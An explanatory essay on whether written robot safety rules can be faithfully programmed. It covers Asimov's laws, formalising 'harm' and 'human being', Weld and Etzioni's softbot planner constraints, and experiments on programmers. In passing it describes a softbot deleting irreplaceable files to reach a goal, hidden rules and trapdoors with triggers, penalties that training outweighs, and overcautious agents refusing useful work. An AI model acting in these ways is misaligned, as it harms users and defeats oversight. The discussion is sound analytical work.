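# Safety Rules for Robots, and Whether Their Programmers Will Carry Them Out

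## What stands between a written safety rule and a robot that obeys it?

Safety rules for robots are statements, usually in ordinary language, of what a machine must or must not do around people. The best-known set is the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov devised for his science fiction stories in the early 1940s. The First Law is that "a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction ...". The Second is that a robot must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third is that a robot must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

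Asimov's First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" in May 1941, and all three laws appeared in "Runaround" in March 1942, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. Asimov credited the formulation to his editor, John W. Campbell, and to a conversation they had in December 1940. Campbell thought the laws were already implicit in Asimov's early robot stories. In the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, Asimov placed a "Zeroth Law" above the others to protect humanity as a whole.

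A robot contains Asimov's Three Laws only if someone chooses to put them in and finds a way to do so. Yet people who raise machine ethics with journalists or policymakers often hear that Asimov has already solved the problem, as Bartneck (2021) remarks in *The Laws Of Robotics*. The makers of the robot bomb wanted a weapon, and in December 1944 a writer in *Astounding Science Fiction*, the magazine that first printed the laws, observed that the bomb violated all three, one after another (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, under *law of robotics*).

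For a robot to obey a written safety rule, its builders must be willing to implement the rule, and the rule must be translated from English into something that controls the robot's motors. Here "builder" means anyone who decides what goes into the machine, whether a programmer, trainer, manager or company. Either condition can be met without the other.

### One rule, followed all the way down

A factory might have the rule "the arm must not strike a person" for a mechanical arm that moves parts around. Five stages separate the wish behind that rule from the arm's movement.

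The *intent* of a rule is what the people who ask for it want to happen or to prevent. Here, the factory's safety manager wants the arm not to hurt anyone working near it. That intent covers many situations the manager has never imagined.

The *written rule* puts the intent into ordinary language, such as "the arm must not strike a person". This rule is narrower than the intent, since the gripper can hurt a worker by catching a finger without striking anyone. The wording can also change from one version to another. In a recording that Bartneck plays, Asimov recites the First Law with "harm" instead of the printed "injure", and the Second with "qualified personnel" instead of "human beings". A child may give the robot orders under the printed version but probably not under the spoken one, so a programmer would have to write different code for each.

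The *formal rule* restates the written one in logic or mathematics, so that each situation either satisfies it or breaks it. Let *d*(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the arm and the nearest part of anybody's body, and let *v*(*t*) be the speed of the fastest-moving part of the arm. One candidate is:

At every time *t*, if *d*(*t*) = 0, then *v*(*t*) = 0.

In other words, the arm never moves while it is touching someone. Under this formula, a person who walks into a motionless arm has not been struck, and a gentle nudge from a moving arm counts the same as a blow. The English rule left both questions open. Somebody has to decide them, and often it is whoever writes the formula. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article that treats the stories as thought experiments in design, Clarke (1993) doubts that a real set of general laws would even be this precise. He argues that drafting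 one would be a political process and would probably end in "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program from.

The *implementation* is the code, settings or training meant to make the machine follow the rule. Suppose a scanner measures the distance from a robot arm to the nearest person, and the program applies a brake whenever the reading falls below a limit *D*. The arm moves at up to 2 metres per second, and people approach it at up to 1.6 metres per second. The brake can take 0.1 seconds to engage and then takes 0.4 seconds to stop the arm at a steady rate. During the delay, the gap can shrink by 0.1 × (2 + 1.6) = 0.36 metres. During the braking, the arm travels at most another 0.40 metres and the person 0.64. The total is 1.40 metres, so a prudent builder sets *D* at 1.5 metres.

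Last comes *behaviour*, meaning what the arm actually does on the factory floor, with dust on the scanner and a new employee who runs.

Engineers separate two kinds of checking along this chain. *Verification* is checking that the machine satisfies its formal rule. For the arm, this consists of the sum above, plus tests to confirm that the brake takes 0.4 seconds and that the program applies it. *Validation* is checking that the formal rule expresses what people intended. A machine can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the gripper is holding a sheet of steel that sticks out half a metre. In the worst case the arm stops ten centimetres from the worker, as calculated, but the edge of the sheet has already hit him. The arm satisfied the formal rule because it touched nobody, but the safety manager never meant to allow this. Checking the code against the formula more carefully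 will not help, since they already agree.

A *faithful implementation* makes the machine behave as the rule's writers intended, including in cases they did not list, such as the steel sheet. This is a much higher standard than passing verification, and it is what people usually mean when they ask whether a robot "has" a safety rule.

Verification has its own weakness, because the program substitutes a sensor reading for the true distance *d* in the formula. Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, call the First Law moot for a similar reason. Robots could not infallibly recognise human beings, and many detected them through indirect cues such as heat and motion, which work only in restricted settings. Machine perception has improved a great deal since 2009, but safety still depends on it, and a proof about distances does not protect a person the scanner fails to detect.

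### Four ways the chain breaks

Sometimes the wording of an instruction doesn't capture its intent. The steel sheet is one example, and Clarke retells another from Asimov, in which someone orders a robot to pull a bar towards it "firmly". The robot is far stronger than a person, so it bends the bar, as the wording allows, and wrecks the control mechanism of an important experiment. "Harm" is harder to interpret than "strike" or "firmly".

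Sometimes a rule is worded adequately and the programmer misreads it. *When the Careless Killer Robots Come* (Paine, 2010) includes a joke about a robot that massacres the customers of a department store because it read the First Law as forbidding it to "inure" a human being. In practice, a programmer is more likely to take "distance to a person" to mean distance to the middle of the torso, so that an outstretched hand is most of a metre closer than the program's figure. If the same programmer writes the tests, they will contain the same mistake.

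A builder may also leave the rule out. Murphy and Woods describe guarded motion, a technique available since the 1960s, in which a person drives the robot but onboard software blocks dangerous moves, such as hitting an obstacle, unless the driver explicitly orders them. Many expensive commercial robots lacked it. Murphy and Woods suggest that the main reason was perhaps the price of the extra sensors, since customers were overconfident that trouble would be rare and saw little point in paying for them. Sometimes only part of a rule is left out. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", robots keep "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless exposure to radiation, so officials obtain robots whose First Law lacks the clause against allowing harm through inaction. As Clarke points out, such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then be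 free not to catch it.

Finally, a builder may add a contrary rule, such as a line of code that switches off the arm's distance check whenever production falls behind schedule. If the builders conceal such a rule from the machine's users, its regulators or the machine itself, it is a *hidden rule*, and the condition that activates it (here, the late schedule) is its *trigger*. Directive 4 in the film *RoboCop* is a well-known fictional case. Clarke's list of risks for any robot that is supposed to carry the laws includes "trapdoors" (concealed ways into a program) and "Trojan horses" (programs that secretly do something other than what they appear to do).

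The first two of these failures are errors, and a builder who learns of one will normally want to fix it. Adding a contrary rule is a choice, though not always a malicious one, since a technician might add an override to test the arm with the safety gate open. An omission can be an error or a choice, because a builder may forget the distance check or may decide the scanner costs too much.

In practice, a deliberate choice can look exactly like a misreading. Clarke quotes a worry from one of Asimov's later novels, that the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". Suppose the arm's program counts someone as a person only if they are wearing a company badge. The written rule hasn't changed, but it no longer protects visitors. The programmer may never have thought about visitors, or a manager may have wanted fewer stoppages. The code would be the same either way, so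 only evidence about the people who wrote it could show which happened.

Mistakes and deliberate choices need different remedies. Careful drafting and wide consultation help when a rule's wording misses its intent, but not when a manager has decided not to buy the scanner. A second programmer working independently, or a mathematical proof, may expose a misreading, but neither is much use if the builder shows the reviewers one program and installs another. Inspections and penalties can influence choices, but no penalty will make an honest engineer think of the steel sheet. Clarke treats preventing, detecting and dealing with "malprogramming" of the laws, "whether intentional or unintentional", as one problem. That is reasonable for an auditor looking at a finished robot, but too coarse for prevention, because the methods that correct errors mostly rely on the builder's cooperation, which is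 missing in the deliberate cases.

### Programmed and trained machines

The arm described so far is a *programmed* robot. A person wrote the instruction to brake at 1.5 metres, and an inspector with access to the code can find and read that line. To make a *trained* robot, builders write a way of scoring behaviour and let the machine practise, often in simulation. An automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the scores are high, so nobody writes down the resulting behaviour.

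Programmers can build a safety rule into a robot arm's training as a penalty. Suppose the arm earns 1 point for each part it places and loses 100 points each time it strikes a person. A cautious style of movement places 500 parts a day and strikes nobody, for a score of 500. A hasty style places 700 and strikes one person, for a score of 600. Training will favour the hasty style. The builder meant to forbid striking people, but the penalty only subtracts points, and the 200 extra parts more than make up for it. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the hasty style scores minus 300 and the cautious one wins. Yet this holds only for situations like those in the practice sessions. If every simulated worker stood upright, the training gives little assurance about how the arm will treat one who kneels.

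All four breaks can also occur in a trained controller, where they are harder to see. A builder can leave the rule out simply by omitting the penalty, or by omitting people from the simulation, and can add a contrary rule by rewarding different behaviour when a particular signal is present. Verification is harder because no single line of code corresponds to the rule. Clarke warned in the 1990s that most of a machine's values would be implicit, with their effects scattered across the system, and so would be hard to replace later. He was not writing specifically about trained networks, but his description fits them well. Builders can combine the two methods by putting a programmed brake around a trained controller. The brake can then be inspected, even though the controller cannot. Some robots take their rules in plain language through a language model, which moves the translation step but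 does not remove it.

### Mathematics in the brain, English on the page

Asimov knew that a sentence cannot run a machine. Characters in his stories point out that the laws inside a robot's brain are mathematical, and that the English wording is only a paraphrase for people. In *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), the robopsychologist Susan Calvin learns to design robot brains on paper and accurately predict their responses. In effect, she has both the formal rule and its verification before anyone builds the robot.

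The English paraphrase isn't even very accurate. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch something from a dangerous place. The Second Law outranks the Third in the English version, so the robot should go in whatever the risk to itself. But the robot is valuable, so its Third Law has been strengthened, and the order was weak. The laws act in its brain as "positronic potentials", forces of varying strength, and the robot ends up circling the danger at the distance where the two forces balance. In a toy version, the order pulls the robot inwards with constant strength *a*, and self-protection pushes it outwards with strength *b*/*r*, where *r* is its distance from the danger. These balance at *r* = *b*/*a*. If the manufacturer doubles *b* to protect its investment, the robot circles twice as far out, even though the wording of the Three Laws hasn't changed. The trained arm's score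 also trades one quantity against another where the English has a strict ranking.

Asimov's stories assume that someone has already correctly turned "injure", "human being" and "order" into mathematics. He could stipulate this and write about what happens afterwards, but people who build real robots can't rely on that. The most confident statement of the assumption in *I, Robot* comes from George Weston, who has bought a robot nursemaid for his daughter. When his wife worries that the robot might go berserk, he tells her that a robot harming a human being is "a mathematical impossibility". He cites a long discussion of the First Law when he bought the robot, and an engineer from the manufacturer who overhauls it twice a year.

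## Why is "do not harm a human being" hard to program?

To build a real robot that follows the First Law, programmers must first define "injure" and "human being" mathematically. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *direct specification* for writing a machine's aims into it as explicit rules. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a summary of his account, gives Asimov's laws as the classic example. Bostrom doubts that direct specification can work for a rule this general. He cites Bertrand Russell, who worked for years on the foundations of mathematics and remarked that people do not realise how vague everything is until they try to make it precise.

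### "A human being"

Most people can recognize a human being without thinking about it, but a program needs a test, and whoever writes the test decides whom the First Law protects. Clarke mentions skin colour, height and accent as features a builder might use, and any of them could exclude some people. In Asimov's 1958 novel *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn*, someone persuades a robot that a short man is not human, so the First Law no longer protects him, even though the law itself is unchanged in the robot's brain.

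The robots in *Robots and Empire* settle on a wider definition, which counts every member of the species *Homo sapiens* as human. A robot's camera picks up shapes and movement, so the builder still has to supply a second test that uses these to identify members of the species.

The boundaries of the definition are also unclear. Clarke asks what happens to it as people acquire artificial limbs, pacemakers and other machinery. If the factory arm's program measures the distance to the nearest warm skin, it treats a worker's prosthetic hand as a tool, and the gripper may close on it. Defining people by their abilities can let robots qualify as human. In one of the stories Clarke discusses, robots must obey human beings who are fit "by mind, character, and knowledge" to give orders, and a robot concludes that his fellow robot is a human being, and fitter than the others.

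### "Injure" and "harm"

Robbie, the nursemaid robot that Weston buys, snatches up the little girl in his care to save her from a tractor, and knocks the breath out of her. If his formula forbade every injury, he would have to leave her where she was. The formula therefore needs a scale for comparing harms.

It isn't obvious what counts as harm. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear, because the truth would hurt them and the First Law doesn't exclude hurt feelings. Bostrom asks how to weigh physical pain against ugly architecture or social injustice, and whether stopping a sadist from tormenting his victim harms the sadist. A builder who counts only bodily injury has a much more workable rule, but that rule permits a robot to terrify people as long as it doesn't injure them.

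Even when every injury is of the same kind, the rule doesn't determine how to spread the risk, which is another of Bostrom's questions. Suppose a robot must choose between giving one person a 1 in 10 chance of a broken arm and giving each of 200 people a 1 in 1,000 chance of one. On average, the first option breaks 0.1 arms and the second breaks 0.2, so a robot that minimises broken arms will put the whole risk on one person. Some people would call that obviously right and others unfair to him, and "do not harm a human being" is compatible with either view. In a line that Clarke quotes, Asimov's later robots "go by numbers" because weighing people's talents or usefulness would take so long that the robots could not act.

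A robot must also know about a harm before it can avoid it. Clarke describes a murder in the novel *The Naked Sun* in which a man tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another robot to serve the milk. Neither robot knowingly hurts anyone. A character in the novel complains that the First Law should only forbid a robot from doing what, "to its knowledge", would injure a human being. A builder can satisfy that version of the law fairly easily by giving the robot less information.

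### "Through inaction"

A builder can satisfy the first half of the First Law by switching the robot off. The second half forbids a robot to let people come to harm, so a robot that is switched off would break it. The philosopher James Moor points out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that this half might oblige robots to roam the world looking for injuries to prevent. Even a robot that stayed at home as someone's assistant would have to interfere with most of that person's plans, because most plans carry some risk.

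Bostrom sharpens the argument by supposing that the First Law means "minimise the probability that any human being comes to harm". The Second Law, on obedience, applies only where it doesn't conflict with the First. But a robot could always do something else that would reduce the probability of harm by a tiny amount. If you order it to make coffee, it could instead stand at the top of the stairs, where it lowers the chance of a fatal fall by perhaps one in a billion. Under a strict ranking, even that reduction takes priority over your order, so the Second and Third Laws never take effect.

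The natural fix is for the builder to tell the robot to ignore any risk below some threshold, say one in a million. The robot can then make the coffee, but the builder has chosen an acceptable level of risk, which the First Law doesn't include. Small risks also add up, so a robot that ignores a one-in-a-million risk a million times will hurt about one person on average.

Programmers must also decide how far ahead the robot should look. Richard Coyne, who writes about technology and culture, asks how much of the future a robot would need to see before it could be sure that someone was going to be harmed and step in. People could also abuse the clause. Clarke imagines a person who threatens to kill himself unless the robot injures someone else. The robot would then break the First Law whether it obeyed or did nothing.

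One option is to drop the inaction clause, as the officials do in "Little Lost Robot". That may be sensible for a factory arm, since nobody expects it to rescue people, but it would remove much of the point of a robot nurse.

### Ranking the laws, or weighing them

Bostrom's difficulty comes from ranking the laws strictly, so that the smallest gain on the First Law outweighs everything below it. The alternative, which Asimov (1942) had already tried in *Runaround*, is to give each law a strength and have the robot follow whichever is stronger when they conflict.

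His robot Speedy circles a danger on Mercury, caught between a weak order and a strong aversion to danger. The order was weak because the engineer Donovan thought fetching selenium from a pool was routine and gave the order without urgency. The aversion was strong because Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", so the manufacturer strengthened his self-protection and mentioned this in the advance notices for the model.

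Each setting was reasonable on its own, since a company would want to protect a costly machine and people do give routine orders casually. Nobody had worked out how the two settings would interact near this particular pool. Weighting the laws kept one from overriding the other, but the resulting balance satisfies neither.

Donovan and his partner, Powell, need the selenium to repair the equipment that keeps them from roasting to death, so the First Law should govern the errand from the beginning. But Donovan's order doesn't mention the danger, so Speedy doesn't know about it. When Powell eventually walks out into the heat and risks his own life, the First Law overrides the deadlock and Speedy comes to save him.

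### Why better definitions run out

A programmer who tries to deal with all this by writing longer definitions will find no natural stopping point. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in the mid-twentieth century, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly applies to a car, but it is much less clear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart said that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by cases where competent speakers can disagree, and he called this feature *open texture*.

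Hart gave two reasons why rules leave some cases unsettled. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, and because they haven't foreseen them, their own aims are unsettled too. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted it quiet and safe, and never considered toy cars. When a child arrives with one, somebody has to decide how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure. Consulting the drafters' intent won't help much, because they had none about toy cars. This is a problem for the standard of faithful implementation, which extends to cases the drafters did not list, because in some of those cases there is nothing to be faithful to until someone decides what the rule should require.

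Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, thought that even the core was less settled than Hart supposed. He imagined veterans who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it would not disturb anyone's peace.

The word "harm" also has clear cases and doubtful ones. A punch in the street is a clear case. A vaccination pierces the skin and hurts, but a robot nurse that refused to give one would be useless. A boxing match, a tattoo and painful physiotherapy are harder to classify. Courts decide such cases one at a time, after the event, with lawyers arguing on each side. A program that tests for harm will return "yes" or "no" for the tattoo immediately, whether or not its author thought about tattoos. A language model may classify many of these cases as most people would, but if nobody has decided whether a case counts as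 harm, the model has no decision to apply.

Coyne goes further, arguing that however precisely a rule is worded, even in formal machine logic, the difficulty lies in applying it to a situation, which takes a kind of understanding that has no rules. Hart's account doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The car is still a vehicle, and a steel arm swinging at a worker's head is still harm. Open texture leaves a builder with many clear cases to get right, though new borderline cases will keep arising.

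### A formula for the First Law

Weld and Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to write the formula anyway in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). They worked on "softbots", software robots that carry out orders on a computer. In one of their examples, a user orders a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

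A softbot of this kind contains a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the planner a numerical score for every state of the world, with harm lowering the score. They decided against it because the planner would have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case would mean examining every plan. Instead, they gave the planner two kinds of condition to respect.

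The stronger kind is called "dont-disturb". The programmer supplies a condition *C*, and no step of the plan may make *C* false where it was true at the start. To protect documents, let *C*(*f*) mean "file *f* is on a backup tape, or file *f* still exists". Call the starting state *W*₀ and the state after step *j* *W*ⱼ. A plan is safe if, for every file *f* and every step *j*:

If *C*(*f*) is true in *W*₀, then *C*(*f*) is true in *W*ⱼ.

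The conditions compare the outcome with the starting state. If a user wants all his files private and one is already public, the softbot need not fix it, but it must not make things worse. The conditions can therefore never contradict one another, since a plan with no steps satisfies them all. Rules of the more familiar form "*C* must always hold" can conflict, and no general procedure can detect every conflict.

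Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each condition. Suppose it is considering deleting a file called "paper.tex". The comparison shows a violation unless the file is on tape. Weld and Etzioni allow four responses:

- The planner may go ahead if the effect was already true at the start. Here it wasn't, because the file exists.
- If the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, the planner may make sure that they don't arise. Deletion is unconditional, so this doesn't help.
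- It may keep *C* true by another route, in this case by copying the file to tape.
- Otherwise it must refuse the action and look for another way to free the space.

So the softbot backs up the paper or leaves it alone. The comparison is fast, and it prevents the accident in the example.

The weaker condition is "restore", which requires the softbot to clean up after itself. For example, it may uncompress a file to search it, but should compress it again before finishing. A user's order overrides "restore" but never "dont-disturb".

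Weld and Etzioni's logical formula doesn't fully capture even this modest wish. In their prose, they say that an order should prevail if the only way to carry it out leaves a file uncompressed. Their formula is stricter, and allows this only if the goal itself logically requires it. If a user asks for a printout and the softbot then has no means of compressing the file again, the result violates the formula even though the prose permits it. Their planner happens to follow the prose, because it abandons any cleanup goal that it can't reach.

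Neither definition refers to people or injury. "Dont-disturb" would protect the arrangement of the cushions as firmly as a life, so the programmer has to list the things worth protecting. A proof that the softbot respects the list doesn't show that the list is complete. The programmer must also describe every effect of every action. If the description of "delete" doesn't record that the file ceases to exist, the comparison finds no conflict and the softbot can delete the paper.

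The formulas also assume that the softbot has complete and correct knowledge of the starting state, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that each action has a fully predictable result. These assumptions are nearly true of a quiet computer with one user but false on any factory floor.

Weld and Etzioni left the inaction half of the First Law mostly alone. They suggested attaching a name to each condition, so that the softbot would also try to stop Sam, or everyone, from violating it, but they saw several problems with this. The softbot doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, so it might tidy away his work before he has finished. They guessed that users would find its vigilance "extremely annoying". In a world it knows only partly, it might also turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers that it could prevent. Their engineering approach led them to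 the same problem as Moor's roaming robot.

They did not claim to have found the right formalisation, and their paper ends with a long list of open questions, including how to handle trade-offs and incomplete information. Their formula avoids Bostrom's objection because it bans a finite list of changes and involves no probabilities, but a machine that has to rely on a sensor must deal with probabilities again.

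### When the robot isn't sure who is there

*Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, from the search-and-rescue robotics centre CRASAR, describes a researcher who told the press that his robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was actually avoiding sources of heat, so it would presumably have avoided a radiator just as well, and been less likely to avoid a person in a well-insulated coat.

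Every detector makes both of these mistakes at some rate, and reducing one usually increases the other. The figures here are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally. The factory arm approaches something 10,000 times a day. It approaches a person 100 times and a box, a trolley or a shadow the other 9,900 times. The arm should stop for people and carry on otherwise. Each failure to stop for a person counts as a violation of the rule, even if nobody gets hurt.

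With its detector at the normal setting, the arm misses 1% of people and stops needlessly for 2% of other things. With 100 people and 9,900 other things a day, that makes 1 violation and 198 needless stops. A more cautious setting misses 0.1% of people but stops needlessly for 10% of other things. Violations fall to one every ten days, and needless stops rise to 990 a day.

| Setting | People missed | False alarms | Violations a day | Needless stops a day |
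|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 2% | 1 | 198 |
| Cautious | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1 | 990 |
| Always stop | 0% | 100% | 0 | 9,900 |

The written rule is "the arm must not strike a person". Only the bottom row satisfies this rule literally, and in that row the arm is useless. Every other row permits some violations, so somebody has to choose how many to allow.

Moving from the normal setting to the cautious one prevents 0.9 violations a day but adds 792 needless stops, or 880 for each violation prevented. If each needless stop wastes ten seconds, the arm is idle for 33 minutes a day at the normal setting and two and three-quarter hours at the cautious one. A manager who keeps the normal setting has in effect judged that preventing one violation is not worth 880 needless stops. He may never have thought of it in those terms, and the number won't appear in any written safety rule.

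A better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once, and buying one is often the right answer. It lowers the error rates in the table, but someone still has to choose a row. The ban has become a trade-off between the two kinds of error, and the same would happen to a "dont-disturb" condition as soon as the planner had only uncertain information about whether the file was on tape. *Beyond Asimov* attributes part of the difficulty with the laws to the fact that physical machines have limited resources and act in uncertain, changing situations.

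### Do narrow rules escape the problem?

Clarke concludes that no set of rules can reliably control robots. He regards Asimov's stories, taken together, as a disproof of the idea they started from.

The stories are weak evidence. Asimov needed plots, and Clarke himself reports that Asimov was relieved that he could always find a new angle in the 61 words of the laws. Failures that a novelist chose can't show how often rules fail. But the difficulties with "human", "harm" and "inaction" don't depend on the plots, so Clarke's conclusion has better support than the stories alone provide.

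Some machines follow their safety rules every day, which is the best reason to doubt that "do not harm a human being" is hard to program. Moor gives the examples of cash machines, which check the customer's balance and often limit withdrawals, and aircraft systems that warn the pilot when the ground or another plane is too close. He calls them *implicit ethical agents* because their designers built in the precautions and the machines do no moral reasoning. Clarke lists the cash machine among his examples of robotic systems, so he can't object that it isn't a robot.

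He also concedes most of the point elsewhere in his article. He writes that some decisions are so highly structured that a known procedure can settle them from well-defined data, which makes them candidates for automation. He warns against delegating any less structured decision to a machine.

A withdrawal limit is about as structured as a rule can be. "No more than £300 a day from this account" refers to numbers in the bank's own records, so the program doesn't have to interpret any vague terms. A builder can give the factory arm a rule that is nearly as structured by putting the arm in a cage, with a switch that cuts its power when the gate is open. The program then doesn't need to define or detect a human being. A switch can fail, but engineers know how to build switches that fail in the "off" position.

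Clarke's conclusion, as he worded it, is therefore too broad. It holds for general rules in open surroundings, where a machine meets things that its builders didn't list. Narrow rules avoid this problem, but they leave out most of the intent behind them. The cash machine keeps to its limit and will still pay out £300 to a customer with a robber standing behind him. The cage doesn't protect a technician who has climbed in and shut the gate after him. People have to handle the cases these rules miss with training, locks and supervision.

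Narrow settings don't always stay narrow, either. Moor describes a program that compared dates correctly until the end of 1999 and then went wrong, though nobody had altered the rule, because its programmers had stored only the last two digits of the year. The arm's rule can fail in the same way if the factory removes the cage so that people can work beside the arm. The gate switch then protects no one, and the builder again needs a test that can tell a worker from a trolley.

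## Do programmers given the same rule write the same program?

A speed limit is about as narrow as a rule can be, since it only compares two numbers. Speeding is also a strict-liability offence, so a court need not ask what the driver knew or intended. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, points out that this makes the offence look easy to turn into an algorithm.

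Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested whether programmers given the same rule write the same program in "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", presented at a robotics and law conference in April 2013. They gave 52 programmers the same driving data and asked each to write a program that would count speeding violations and issue mock tickets.

### One commute, 52 programs

The data came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, which had recorded the car's speed over an hour-long commute. The researchers compiled a matching list of speed limits by hand. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks and worked independently.

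One group of students had to implement "the letter of the law". Others received a carefully written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy and the researchers explained aloud, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

Every program had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, yet the programs issued different numbers of tickets. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers put this down to the assumptions and legal interpretations the programmers had to make. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether to punish every violation or follow the law's intent and tolerate small ones, and how many offences a driver commits by staying above the limit for a while.

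Suppose the car records its speed once a second and the driver spends ten minutes above the limit. That produces 600 readings above the limit. The law forbids exceeding the limit, but it may not specify how many violations this driver has committed. The question rarely comes up when a police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, but a program needs a rule for counting violations.

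The number also depends on how much tolerance the program allows. In an invented example, the limit is 55 miles per hour, and a driver does 57 for four minutes, 62 for two minutes and 57 for another four.

| Tickets issued | No tolerance | 5 mph tolerance | 10 mph tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each reading above the threshold | 600 | 120 | 0 |
| One for each minute above it | 10 | 2 | 0 |
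| One for each continuous stretch above it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the manufacturer fits a sensor that takes ten readings a second, the 600 tickets become 6,000 for the same driving. Counting each continuous stretch of speeding as one offence avoids that problem, but a driver whose speed flickers between 55 and 56 every second for ten minutes starts a new stretch every other second and gets 300 tickets. The programmer could require thirty seconds at or below the limit before a new offence can begin, but would then have to justify the choice of thirty seconds.

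All these programs enforce the speed limit, and none of the programmers misread it. The programs differ because the rule leaves some questions open. These questions are not quite the borderline cases of open texture, because everyone agrees that 57 is more than 55.

Some of the students with the "letter of the law" instruction found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would, since officers usually let drivers exceed the limit by five or ten miles per hour. After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Although they had built what they were asked to build, all but one said no. The other said yes, provided she could add a back door that exempted her.

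The experiment shows that even a simple rule leaves a programmer room to choose. It is weaker evidence of how much professionals would differ, because the participants were students at a single academy working on a class assignment with data from one commute. Ticket counts also can't separate differences in interpretation from ordinary bugs, because there is no agreed correct count to compare them with.

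### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

An experiment that measures programmers' mistakes rather than their choices needs a rule with one right answer in every case. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson used such a rule in a 1984 experiment, published in 1986, on N-version programming. In this technique, several people separately write a program for the same job, the programs run side by side, and the system takes the majority's answer. Engineers had already used two-program versions in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

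The theory behind the technique assumes that separately written programs fail independently. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 cases, any two should fail together once in a million. There are three pairs, so a majority vote should go wrong about three times in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student's program had to read up to 100 simulated radar echoes, test fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. One condition was whether a set of echoes would fit inside a circle of a given radius. Researchers elsewhere had already used the specification and found ambiguities, which Knight and Leveson removed.

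The students could not discuss the project with one another. They emailed their questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone got the answer. A program had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases. Each program produced 241 results per case, which they compared with those of a separately tested reference program, counting any discrepancy as a failure.

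Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs tended to fail on the same cases. If they had failed independently at their recorded rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed 936 times, including on all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one case.

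We can calculate from the published counts how much voting would have helped. A program picked at random failed about 700 times in the million cases. Among three programs picked at random, two or more failed together about 37 times, so a vote would have made failures 19 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together only about once, an improvement of more than 600 times. Voting would still have helped, but an engineer who assumed independent failures would have expected a failure rate more than thirty times too low.

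Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Some of the rest were typing mistakes. One student typed the wrong index for a coordinate, which caused 1,297 failures.

The shared faults were subtler. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to compare numbers to a limited precision, and to four decimal places the cosine of half a degree (0.99996) is the same as the cosine of zero. Other students had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. When they do, the angle at one of the points can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student tested for only one of these.

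The shared faults arose because several students misunderstood some geometry or numerical analysis in the same way. Knight and Leveson did not think that any of these faults came from the wording of the specification. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

The same could happen with the factory arm. If two programmers both measure the distance to the torso and forget the outstretched hand, their programs will agree and both be wrong. Adding a second independent programmer therefore protects against misreadings less than it seems to. Some engineers had proposed testing two programs on a very large number of cases and treating every case on which they agreed as correct, but this would miss any error the programs shared.

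Most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees, so professionals might have done better. But the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, contained several of the shared faults. A more serious limitation is that the experiment used only one programming problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Almost twenty years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still described the correlation of faults as debatable.

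### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

In both experiments, students wrote short programs that nobody was going to use. The State of Colorado had professionals encode a large body of law in a computer system that decided who could receive food stamps and Medicaid, public health insurance mainly for people on low incomes. The legal scholar Danielle Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. Much of her evidence comes from the release notes in which the state recorded its corrections.

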